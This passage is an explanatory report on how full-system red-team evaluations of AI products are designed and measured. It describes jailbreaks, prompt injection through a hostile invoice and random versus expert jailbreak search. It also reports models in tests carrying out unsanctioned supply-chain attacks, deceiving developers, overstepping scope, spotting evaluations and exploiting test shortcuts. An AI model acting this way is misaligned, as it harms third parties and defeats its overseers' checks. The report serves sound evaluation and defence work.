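# Red-Teaming AI Systems: Full-System Attack Tests and What They Borrow from Critical Infrastructure and Security Auditing

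## What does it mean to red-team a whole AI system?

A red team attacks a system as an adversary would, but with the owner's permission, and reports what it finds. Armies and computer-security departments used red teams for decades before AI companies did. AI red-teaming spread after ChatGPT's public release in November 2022. It usually tests whether a product's safeguards work, meaning any measures meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions.

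A full-system attack evaluation targets an AI product as deployed to customers, with all its safeguards running together. This product is a system, although people often speak of red-teaming "a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation. Its glossary defines a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface, for practical use.

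### What surrounds the model

A bakery chain might have an AI assistant that answers customers, reads suppliers' invoices, places orders, and must never reveal the recipe for the chain's best-selling biscuit. In a large AI company's product, the secret would be something like weapon-making instructions, but the layers of protection would be much the same.

The model at the centre of the system has learned to refuse certain requests. Developers teach refusal partly through human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they rate highly. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they construct attacks that make the model fail and then train it to handle them. Adversarial training needs concrete examples of failure, so developers are always patching against attacks they have already seen while attackers look for new ones.

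The next component is a classifier, a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. The bakery could use one classifier to screen each customer's message before it reaches the assistant and another to check each draft answer for traces of the recipe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates such filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them.

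The assistant's tools and data sources also need protection. Once the assistant opens invoices and places orders, it takes in text that no customer typed, and its mistakes have consequences outside the chat window. Developers can train the model to rank instructions by origin, with the operator's standing instructions first, the user's second and anything a tool returns last. They can also screen what the tools return and run the assistant in a sandbox that limits what it can access. These protections are newer than those for the chat itself. *AgentRedBench* (2026), which proposes its own classifier for tool output, reports that four earlier guard systems were all trained on chat-style data and not on tool output.

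The outer layers screen and monitor users. Companies check accounts before granting access, and for sensitive uses they may vet customers much as a bank does. Later, they review usage records for signs of abuse that no single message would reveal, and close the accounts responsible. This can't undo an answer already given, but it can end a long campaign of attempts. Some misuse is still hard to detect this way, and bans can also affect researchers who are testing a product in good faith.

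Security engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. It uses several independent layers, so that if one fails, the others still prevent harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares it to combining vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which works perfectly alone. The comparison holds only to the extent that the layers are independent. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* noted research in which even multiple layers proved vulnerable.

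### The vocabulary of attack

A jailbreak is an input that gets a system to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a customer could ask the bakery's assistant for a bedtime story about a baker who reads her recipe aloud, and get a story containing the real recipe. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. The customer's request would be universal if the same request, with only the name of the cake changed, extracted most of the recipes in the company's book. Attackers value universal jailbreaks because they need to find one only once and can then reuse or share it.

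Prompt injection is a different kind of attack, in which somebody hides instructions in material that an AI system reads so that the system acts against its user. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain an instruction to order a thousand sacks of flour. A manager who asks the assistant to summarize the invoice has done nothing wrong and may never see the instruction.

Whether either attack should worry the bakery depends on its threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want, and what skill, access, time and money they have. The attacker might be a rival baker with a free account and a spare afternoon, or a dismissed head of IT with a grudge and a month to spend. A defence that stops the baker may do nothing against the former head of IT.

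Testers usually report their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed under a stated definition of success. If 20 of 100 attempts produce the recipe, the rate is 20%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write out what hides behind such a figure. Their threat model has three parts: a criterion *s* for what truly counts as success, a distribution *D* of the harmful requests that matter, and conditions *C* such as the attacker's resources and information. No tester can apply *s* directly to thousands of answers. A judge *J* stands in for it, and looks at each request *P* and response *R* and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. For *n* attempts, one each, the reported rate is then

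ASR = (1/*n*) × Σ *J*(*R*ᵢ; *P*ᵢ)

so the number depends on *J* while the question was about *s*. A precise criterion can also be a useless one. Chouldechova and colleagues offer the example of counting any response that contains the word "hibiscus".

The judge can be a person, but more often it is a judge model, an AI model that decides whether an attack succeeded. For the bakery, it would read each answer and decide whether it contains the recipe, which is hard when an answer gives a plausible recipe with the wrong amount of butter. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case involving fake news. A model asked for a false story writes an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is untrue. A program that searches for refusal phrases finds none and counts the attack as successful, while a human reader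 may see nothing that could harm anyone.

They then measured how much this matters. They ran two attacks on two of Meta's Llama models, using 520 harmful requests from a standard list, and gave the identical outputs to eight automatic judges: a phrase-matching program, three classifiers and four sets of instructions for a general-purpose model. For one of the attacks, a human also labelled all 1,040 responses and found success rates of 4.2% on one model and 5.0% on the other. The automatic judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One classifier rated the older Llama model as more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9%, a gap that was not significant after statistical correction). Another rated it as less vulnerable (3.5% against 7.7%), largely because that classifier flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The human labels come from one person, the first author, so they are only a reference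 point. The two models are also small and old by now, so the useful finding is how much the judges disagreed about the same text, and the percentages don't describe current products.

### Four activities that go by similar names

Much confusion about AI testing comes from treating the following as interchangeable.

| Activity | State of the safeguards | What it asks | At the bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
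| Capability test | Off | What can the model do? | Does the model know the recipe at all? |
| Component test | One, on its own | Does this safeguard work? | How many of 1,000 sample texts does the output filter sort correctly? |
| Full-system attack evaluation | All on, as deployed | Can an attacker of a stated kind get through? | Can testers with ordinary accounts get the recipe from the live product before a ban stops them? |
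| Audit | Whatever the standard requires | Does the product or the company meet a set of written requirements? | Did the chain run the tests it promised, and keep the records? |

Testers run capability tests with safeguards off because, when a model refuses to give a recipe, they can't easily tell whether it is following its training or doesn't know the recipe. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies' published safety frameworks commonly call for a capability evaluation first. After the company adds safeguards, the frameworks call for an analysis of the remaining risk or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Red-teaming often supplies part of that evidence.

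Component tests are mislabeled most often. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) presents a red-teaming framework and describes its deepest layer as a benchmark, which applies a library of attacks at scale to a collection of harmful requests. One model generates or transforms the attacks, a second is the target, and a third judges the responses. This is a sensible way to measure how often a model's refusals fail, but it doesn't test the bakery's account checks and bans or anything else outside the model.

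Unlike a red-team exercise, an audit need not involve any attack. *Terms and definitions*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes an AI audit as an evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a normative framework, meaning a set of rules laid down beforehand. If those rules required only paperwork, a product could pass the audit and still be compromised by the first competent attacker.

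Penetration testing, a term from computer security, also differs from red teaming. Penetration testers simulate cyberattacks on an agreed computer system, network or application to find and fix its weaknesses, and the defenders generally know about the test. A red team in the security sense starts from an adversary's goal and takes any route the rules of engagement allow, often without warning the defenders, so the exercise also tests whether they notice the attack. At the bakery, a penetration tester would look for weaknesses in the login page and the ordering software, while a red team would try to obtain the recipe and might do it by telephoning a shop manager. The defenders are called the blue team. According to NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the blue team typically has to defend over a significant period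 and in a representative operational setting, conditions that few published tests of AI models resemble.

### From war games to chatbots

The colours come from military simulation. In the 1960s the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran Cold War exercises for the US military in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour scheme further back, to a tabletop war game the Prussian army adopted in 1812.

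Computer security developed its own version of red-teaming. By the 1970s the US government and its contractors were sending "tiger teams" to break into shared computers, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency formed red teams to assess classified systems. A second kind of red-teaming, which challenges a plan or a consensus rather than breaking into a system, became more prominent after the attacks of September 2001. The CIA set up a unit called Red Cell, and the US Army opened a school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to question their own side's assumptions.

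The AI field took the term from computer security and changed its meaning again. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a public contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. The challenges included getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem or reveal a fake credit card number. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, objected that red teaming had come to mean typing clever prompts. It argued that this resembled software stress testing more than an emulated attack, and that it left out threats such as theft of the model.

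### The dispute over the word

Official definitions of red-teaming differ, even within NIST's glossary. Its *red team* entry describes a group of people authorised to emulate a potential adversary's attack. Its *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry requires only "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often in collaboration with the developers. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 used the same broad wording. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* pointed out that this wording does not necessarily require adversarial attacks. The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, adds that dedicated teams using adversarial methods do most of this work. CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, calls red-teaming an "evolving term" for any of a number of testing exercises.

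Majumdar and colleagues think the change has been a loss. They argue that red teaming was a critical-thinking exercise that questioned a project from its conception, and that in AI it has narrowed to finding flaws in finished models. They want both micro-level red teaming, which probes the model, and macro-level red teaming, which examines the whole system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. For the bakery, macro-level red teaming would begin by asking whether it needs an AI assistant and end by asking what happens to the customer records when the assistant is switched off.

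Majumdar and colleagues' appeal to the original meaning of red-teaming is weaker than it looks. By their own chronology, NSA teams were attacking computer systems in the 1980s, well before the Army's school built a curriculum around critical analysis, so hunting for flaws also has a long history. Their complaint about scope doesn't depend on that history and has better support. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that current practice covers narrow slices of risk, chosen because they are easy to measure, fit a compliance rule or have caused public controversy. A separate review of 76 red-teaming papers, by Wan and colleagues, found that 66 reported an attack success rate and only 11 assessed how varied the attacks were. The two papers share authors, and the review covers academic venues, so neither shows what companies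 do in private. Majumdar and colleagues report no trial of their proposed scheme, and they concede that cybersecurity methods may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically.

Others use the term more broadly. Chouldechova and colleagues apply "red teaming" to adversarial testing, jailbreaking and related approaches, and in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* the adversary can be an automated system or a person. Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, instead propose bringing the AI practice back into cyber red teaming as a specialised branch. The broad meaning is convenient, and automation alone doesn't disqualify a test, since an automated attacker can revise its attack in response to the target just as a person can. But a fixed list of prompts can't adapt, and calling both "red teaming" hides a difference that directly affects how much a good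 result is worth.

The ambiguity becomes a practical problem when a rule or contract uses the word. A company told to red-team its product could run an automated benchmark overnight or hire skilled attackers for three months, and truthfully report either as compliance. CSET warned regulators about this kind of loose requirement. In April 2025, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC registered a project for a technical specification on AI red teaming, and the first item in its scope is definitions and terminology.

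## How is an attack evaluation designed?

The value of a report of "no successful attacks" depends on decisions the testers make before the first attack. In roughly this order, they decide what claim the test should support, which attacker to imitate, which version of the product to attack, what they may see and know, which harmful requests or forbidden actions they will try to get the system to carry out, what the budget is, what counts as success, and when to stop.

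### The claim

A test needs something specific to support or refute, and "our assistant is safe" is too vague. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading companies' models, tells developers to begin by stating what their safeguards must achieve. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, has five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must do. The developer turns a usage rule, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. Ideally it also names the attackers it has in mind and its assumptions. The bakery would write that its safeguards must stop a customer with no inside knowledge from getting the biscuit recipe.
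2. List the safeguards. System safeguards stop people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour (the bakery's trained refusals and its two classifiers). Access safeguards keep attackers out altogether (account checks and bans). Maintenance safeguards keep the others working over time (perhaps a monthly update of the classifiers). Protection against theft of the model is outside the scheme.
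3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, and document it. The evidence can come from red-teaming, either of all the safeguards together or of single components, from fixed sets of test prompts, or from automated attacks. AISI wants third parties to collect the evidence or to assess what the developer collected.
4. Plan regular retests, because new jailbreaks appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the retest plan are enough, and write a justification. AISI suggests that third parties criticise it and that developers publish a version, with sensitive details removed if necessary.

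The underlying paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template, a list of questions that guides a developer through the assessment. Standard questions make it harder to skip a step and help outsiders compare developers' answers. The developer still decides how strong the safeguards must be, because it writes its own requirement in step one, and a modest requirement is easy to meet. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, there is still no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or to compare them across models.

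OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sorts claims into three kinds: what a model can do, how well its safeguards resist a given attack, and how models compare under equal conditions. Each kind of claim needs a suitable harness, the software around a model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and retries. To measure capability, evaluators should use the strongest credible setup. To test safeguards, they should mount the strongest attack the adversary in question could credibly carry out. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same.

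Confusing these claims leads to bad conclusions. If the bakery ran the same standard attacks on two assistants, it could learn which one resisted them better, but it still wouldn't know whether either would resist an attack by its dismissed head of IT. Similarly, a refusal spoils a capability measurement but is part of what testers want to measure in a safeguard test.

### The attacker and the tools

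In a later survey of red-teaming tools, CSET calls the threat model the core design feature of an exercise because it determines which tests are allowed and which outputs count as harmful. One of its examples is a company's AI assistant that can read and send emails and has access to private data. Attackers with some knowledge of the system use prompt injection in emails to make the assistant send them the data. The example also lists the consequences for the company and possible defences, such as alerting human support staff.

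In the survey's other example, a general chatbot gives false legal advice to ordinary users, who act on it without any attacker being involved. The survey thus uses "threat model" more broadly than security testers do. Their threat models describe an attacker, whose skill, time and money later set the test's budget. Nuclear regulators specify an official attacker, called a design basis threat, so that a site's operator can't choose a weak one.

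AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) recommends that when the feared attacker is inexperienced, the prompts should reflect that inexperience. Prompts polished by an expert would test a different threat. Testers could instead take prompts directly from recorded conversations between inexperienced users and AI systems.

The choice of software can change the threat model without anyone noticing. CSET compares this to a bank that hires a red team to get into its vault. Lockpicks and rope suit a team imitating burglars, while personnel files suit a team planning to talk an employee into opening the door. If the team fails, the bank learns something about the kind of attack it equipped the team for, but little about the other kind.

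The survey covered 23 tools, 18 of which could run tests directly against a target. Some resemble benchmarks. Garak, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, mainly imitates attackers who use oddly formatted prompts to make a model disregard its earlier instructions, so a bakery that picks Garak because it is quick to run will mainly be testing against that kind of attacker. Such tools are convenient and run many tests at once, but a fixed set of prompts may miss attacks that develop over a conversation. Others, such as AISI's Inspect, are closer to toolkits, and testers supply their own data and code. More than half of the 18 used an AI model to score the answers, and none had explicit support for human scoring. The survey found nothing in their documentation about how reliable the scores were.

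### The exact product under test

The configuration is everything that defines the tested system beyond the model's name, including its settings, instructions, tools and active safeguards. AISI's test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release shows how much the configuration matters.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test in which the institute gave Astra a cybersecurity exercise and watched whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. A supply-chain attack corrupts software that other people rely on. AISI used a tool called Petri, in which language models simulate the whole scenario, so none of Astra's actions affected a real system. AISI also turned off Astra's cyber classifiers because they would have blocked the behaviour it wanted to observe.

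GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Inside the simulation, Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects.

The 29.2% figure describes the model under these conditions. In the product customers use, OpenAI combines trained refusals with classifiers, later detection of abuse and action against the people responsible. AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block this behaviour, but a test with the classifiers off can't measure how often those safeguards would succeed. The figure therefore doesn't measure the risk customers face, though the classifiers don't make it irrelevant.

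The configuration also included the instructions and the simulated environment. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. The attack rate might have been different if the reply had been a plain "no". When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently.

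The test also falls outside OpenAI's three kinds of claim because it measured a propensity, meaning what a model tends to do without being asked. OpenAI leaves evaluating propensities to further work.

A test's configuration can also endanger people outside the test. In an earlier exercise, AISI tested seven models over 122 runs on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for attack practice. It gave the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it, and it turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. Both choices had sound reasons, but the agents took what AISI called sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. OpenAI says the task prompt had identified the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope. Penetration testers put such limits in their rules of engagement, but an AI agent may also need a network that physically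 blocks access to anything out of scope.

Sometimes the testers don't get the configuration they planned. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later test in which GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company's research network in every completed run. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no human or AI team was responding to attacks. A misconfigured router also let the models pose as machines already inside the network. The result is still impressive, but the models started from a better position than AISI had intended, which made the task easier.

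### What the testers may see and know

In a black-box test, the testers see only what an ordinary user sees. In a white-box test, they can inspect the system's internals, such as the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its standing instructions and its classifiers' scores. Many tests fall somewhere between. The bakery's rival would have only black-box access, while the dismissed head of IT would fall between the two, remembering which classifiers the bakery bought and roughly how it set them up.

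The natural starting point is to give testers the same knowledge a real attacker would have. There is a case for giving them more, because a test lasts for weeks while real attackers can keep trying for as long as the product exists, and inside knowledge partly makes up for the shorter time. But if a white-box attack succeeds using that knowledge, this doesn't prove that an outsider would have found it.

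Extra access can also change how evaluators interpret a good result. Apollo, an outside evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when high scores might block its release. The model answered correctly, and Apollo would have had little reason to doubt that result without the records of the model's intermediate reasoning that OpenAI supplied. In 52% of samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in these records that the model recognised it was in an alignment evaluation, compared with none in the control condition.

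### Harmful requests and forbidden actions

Testers need a set of harmful requests to evaluate a chatbot, or a list of forbidden actions, such as placing an order the user never asked for, to evaluate an agent that uses tools. The result covers only the requests or actions they included. AISI found that models' performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a weak result in one area is little evidence of how much help a model could give in another.

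AISI's experts probe models in two ways. In scenario-based probing, they test whether a model helps with defined steps of a particular crime, for example. In goal-based probing, they start with an aim, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model can advance it. Results from the first are easier to compare across models, while the second leaves more room for routes the designers didn't think of.

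Some requests are too dangerous to test directly, so testers use safer substitutes. AISI asks domain experts to help check that a substitute is a fair stand-in. The bakery can load a decoy recipe in place of the real one, as long as the decoy is equally complicated and the classifiers protect it in the same way.

The testers should also develop their attacks on one set of requests and measure them on another. Otherwise, they may tune an attack to the quirks of the first set and overstate how widely it works. Public request lists are also risky because a developer may already have trained its model on them. OpenAI recommends private or newly written tasks where possible.

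Who chose the test requests matters more when safeguards pass than when they fail. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, it found a universal jailbreak that worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had provided. That failure is convincing even though OpenAI chose the requests. If every attack had failed, a sceptic could reasonably have asked whether OpenAI had left out the requests its safeguards handled worst.

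### The budget

An attacker needs working hours, queries, accounts, money and, increasingly, computing power to run AI models that carry out the attack. AI developers measure this computing power in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. In one AISI cyber evaluation that OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. AISI also found that models kept making progress with larger budgets on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network.

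These are measurements of capability, but attacks on safeguards have the same problem. If the testers were still making progress when their budget ran out, the result is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. OpenAI wants reports to say so. It also warns that an excessive budget can make a problem look more likely or severe than it is, which is a fair concern if the bakery's only plausible attacker would spend just an afternoon on the attack.

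The budget should also include time for skilled preparation. In the GPT-5.5 safeguard test, AISI used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build a custom harness that applied the jailbreak across requests and over several turns. A team without time to build such a harness could have found the same weakness but underestimated its severity.

OpenAI also recommends considering the expected cost per success, since a low success rate may not matter to an attacker who can cheaply try again. Help Net Security reported that the median run in the research-network test cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so an individual could afford a run with either model.

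### Success and stopping

The testers should write down what counts as a success before they see any results. If they wait, they will have to decide whether a nearly correct recipe counts while knowing how that decision changes the headline figure. AISI aims to define in advance which evaluation results would put a model over a danger threshold. It grades open-ended answers using experts' marking guides and checks its automatic graders against human experts' scores.

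Someone must still read a sample of the apparent successes. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, first estimated roughly 13 hours for GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that some successes exploited shortcuts in the test, and excluding them reduced the estimate to about 6 hours. An automated attacker could exploit a judge model in a similar way, for instance by getting the target system to give an answer that looks like a recipe but contains nothing secret.

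A stopping rule prevents testers from quitting as soon as they like the result. The rule can be to stop at the first confirmed success, which is enough to refute a claim that no such attack exists, or to continue until the budget runs out. If testers want to estimate a rate, they can continue until the estimate is precise enough. AISI has released optstop, a tool that directs further runs to where uncertainty is still high.

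A third approach is to use the results of automated tests to decide whether more manual testing is needed. AISI described three tiers in 2024. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Concerning results lead to one to two weeks of more manual work, and further concerns lead to several weeks of testing with full expert red-teaming. This saves skilled labour, but if the automated tests miss a weakness, the experts won't look for it. AISI listed this as an open question.

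### One design from claim to stopping rule

Suppose the bakery wants to claim that a rival with no inside knowledge can't get the biscuit recipe from the bakery's AI assistant. The assistant is trained to refuse requests for the recipe, classifiers screen its inputs and outputs, and the bakery closes any account after five blocked attempts.

The testers attack an exact copy of the current product, with every safeguard running and a decoy recipe inside. They have only black-box access, through ordinary accounts. Each attempt is one conversation, in which they may ask for the whole recipe or collect it in pieces. An attempt succeeds if it yields every ingredient in the decoy recipe, with each quantity within 5% of the decoy's. A baker checks every apparent success against the decoy. The testers stop at the first confirmed success or when their last account is closed.

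Now suppose the product has a weakness that nobody knows about, and one attempt in 500 gets through. Assume for simplicity that attempts are independent and that the safeguards block every failed one, so each account allows five attempts. If *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1/500, the same product gives very different results depending on how many accounts the team has.

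| Accounts | Attempts | Chance that the team gets the recipe | Chance that the product passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1% | 99% |
| 50 | 250 | 39% | 61% |
| 500 | 2,500 | 99% | 1% |

The product was almost certain to pass a test with one account despite the weakness, whereas a pass with 500 accounts would be good evidence that no weakness of this size exists. Supporting even the narrow claim about a rival with one account takes more than one run, because a product that revealed the recipe in one attempt out of ten would still resist all five of five attempts 59% of the time.

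The bakery can also estimate how much it would cost to steal the recipe. If one attempt in 500 succeeds, an attacker needs about 100 accounts on average. If each account costs $3 to set up, the attack costs about $300, which the rival can probably afford.

The formula also doesn't account for real attackers learning as they go. A skilled team might fail for two weeks, find a universal jailbreak in the third, and then succeed on almost every attempt without triggering the account ban. That product would pass a one-week test however many accounts the testers had. So the bakery's claim has to include the testers' hours and skill as well as the number of accounts. For example, the bakery could claim that two experienced testers, with 50 accounts and 40 hours each, failed to get the recipe from this version of the assistant.

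## Do human attackers find what automated attacks miss?

The bakery could spend its testing budget on two experienced testers for 40 hours each, or on software that sends the assistant thousands of attacks overnight. The software costs far less per attack, but if people regularly find weaknesses it misses, a clean result from software alone is weak evidence that the recipe is safe.

Human attackers find many flaws that a fixed list of prompts misses, but their advantage over programs that revise their attacks after each response is smaller and less certain.

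### Ways to produce attacks

The cheapest method is to send every model the same fixed set of attack prompts. Scale AI's *Fortress* has more than 1,000 prompts written by experts, 500 of them public. It pairs each prompt with a harmless request to check whether the model also refuses things it should answer. Any team can repeat such a test, but it covers only attacks already written down, and it becomes less useful as developers learn to block them. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier set of 1,000 prompts, has been labeled "deprecated" since January 2025.

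In random recombination, testers break known techniques into parts and a program reassembles the parts at random. The program can try far more attacks, with the queries as the only expense, but it can't use an idea that nobody gave it.

Adaptive search sends an attack, scores the response and uses the score to choose the next attack. It can find weaknesses peculiar to one target, but it takes many queries. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a well-known method that makes 512 queries in each of 500 rounds. That comes to 256,000 queries to produce a string of 20 tokens.

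An AI attacker is a language model that writes attacks, sometimes over a whole conversation. It is adaptive only if it receives the target's responses. A prompt that a model rewrites once without that feedback is still a fixed attack.

Models can rank differently on safety depending on whether attackers use single prompts or conversations. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes a test of 15 commercial models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks. Against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the success rate rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% over several turns. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, by contrast, did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest multi-turn rate of the group, about 8%.

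The remaining methods use people. An expert can invent an attack that no existing collection includes, but this may take weeks, and a second expert would try different things. A bounty pays anyone who succeeds. A public competition gives a crowd the same targets and ranks the results. Both attract people the company wouldn't have thought to hire, though the organisers can't control how hard anyone tries.

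| Method | Main cost | Coverage | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt set | Writing the prompts once | Attacks already known | High, until developers train against the prompts |
| Random recombination | Queries | Many mixtures of known techniques | High, with the same list of combinations |
| Adaptive search | Very many queries per target | Weaknesses of one target | Moderate, since each run can take a different path |
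| AI attacker | Queries to two models | Conversations as well as single prompts | Moderate, and lost if the attacking model changes |
| Individual expert | Weeks of skilled work | Can include new ideas | Low |
| Bounty | Rewards and checking of claims | Whatever participants choose to try | Low |
| Public competition | Prizes and a platform | A wide variety of people and ideas | Low, though organisers can keep the attacks |

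### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, published a ranking of commercial models that also works as an experiment on random and expert-chosen attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

The team collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Developers patch prompts that circulate widely, so the team usually kept the idea behind a prompt and rewrote the text. The 67 techniques allow more than 100 million combinations. A program drew 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced red-teamer then assembled another 500, choosing techniques they expected to work well together. Both sets covered the same 23 basic approaches roughly evenly, which kept the expert from using only a favourite approach.

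The attacks covered 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half the goals are requests for technical information that has little legitimate use, with no reason given. In the other half, the wording makes the harmful purpose obvious. Two outside experts rated each technical goal. They agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous knowledge overlaps more with ordinary industry. To check that the models needed jailbreaking, the team also sent each goal ten times with no attack. Claude Fable 5 never complied, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with one goal each, and Grok 4.5 complied with 15.

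Trying all 1,500 combinations on every goal and on four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts. Instead, the team used a screen with three stages:

1. Every combination faces 8 goals in each domain, and goes on to the next stage for that model and domain if it succeeds on at least 4.
2. The survivors face 24 new goals in the domain and must succeed on at least half.
3. Those that remain face all 72 goals. A combination that succeeds on at least 75%, which means 54 goals, counts as a universal jailbreak.

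The first stage takes 240,000 attempts for the four models and is fairly lenient. If attempts are independent, an attack that truly works on 75% of goals has a 97% chance of passing. One that works on 25% has an 11% chance, and if it passes, it will probably fail later.

A judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, scores each response on whether it complies, whether it addresses the attacker's goal, and how much of the harmful content listed in that goal's marking guide it contains. An attack counts as a success only if the response passes on all three. This matters because some models now answer a dangerous question with only the safe part of the answer, which a less strict judge would count as a success.

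These were the results for the four newest models:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

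Each jailbreak in the table is universal in at least one domain, but no combination was universal in biology for any of the four models, including the two weak ones. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave explained that developers started with biology and have had the longest to improve those safeguards. This fits the results of the test without attacks, in which Gemini's outer filters blocked nearly all the biological requests, and none of the cyber requests, before the model produced anything.

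Newer models weren't always harder to break. None of the ten universal biology jailbreaks that the expert had found in Grok 4.3 worked on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

The $58 and $278 are FAR.AI's average spending on random search per universal jailbreak found. A real attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for someone who screens candidates cheaply and stops at the first that proves reliable. Outside biology, the estimates were $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. Both sets of figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as prices. The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound that applies only to an attacker who searches in the same way.

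### What the expert added

The raw counts understate the expert's advantage, because the expert had half as many attempts. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 46% and 1.8%. The expert's jailbreaks also worked across three or more domains far more often than the random ones.

Gleave attributed this partly to common sense. Many random combinations use the same idea twice, while an expert picks parts that complement each other. He also thought people were better at recognising attacks that would generalise, whereas a search program tends to select whatever scores well on the current case.

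The team then ranked the ten pairs of a susceptible model and a domain, such as Gemini and explosives, by average success rate, once for random attacks and once for expert attacks. The two rankings almost matched, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would be a perfect match). Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already exposed.

That conclusion is right for this experiment, but the design made it likely. The expert had to build every attack from the same 67 techniques as the program, so the comparison only tests whether an expert is better at choosing from a known collection. The main reason for hiring an expert is to get new ideas, which this design couldn't test. The experiment also had only one expert and a small sample of ten pairs from two models.

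Because of this correlation, the bakery could still reasonably use an inexpensive random search to find out which of its secrets the assistant protects worst, though the results would give a poor estimate of how often a skilled attacker succeeds.

### How firm is a result of zero?

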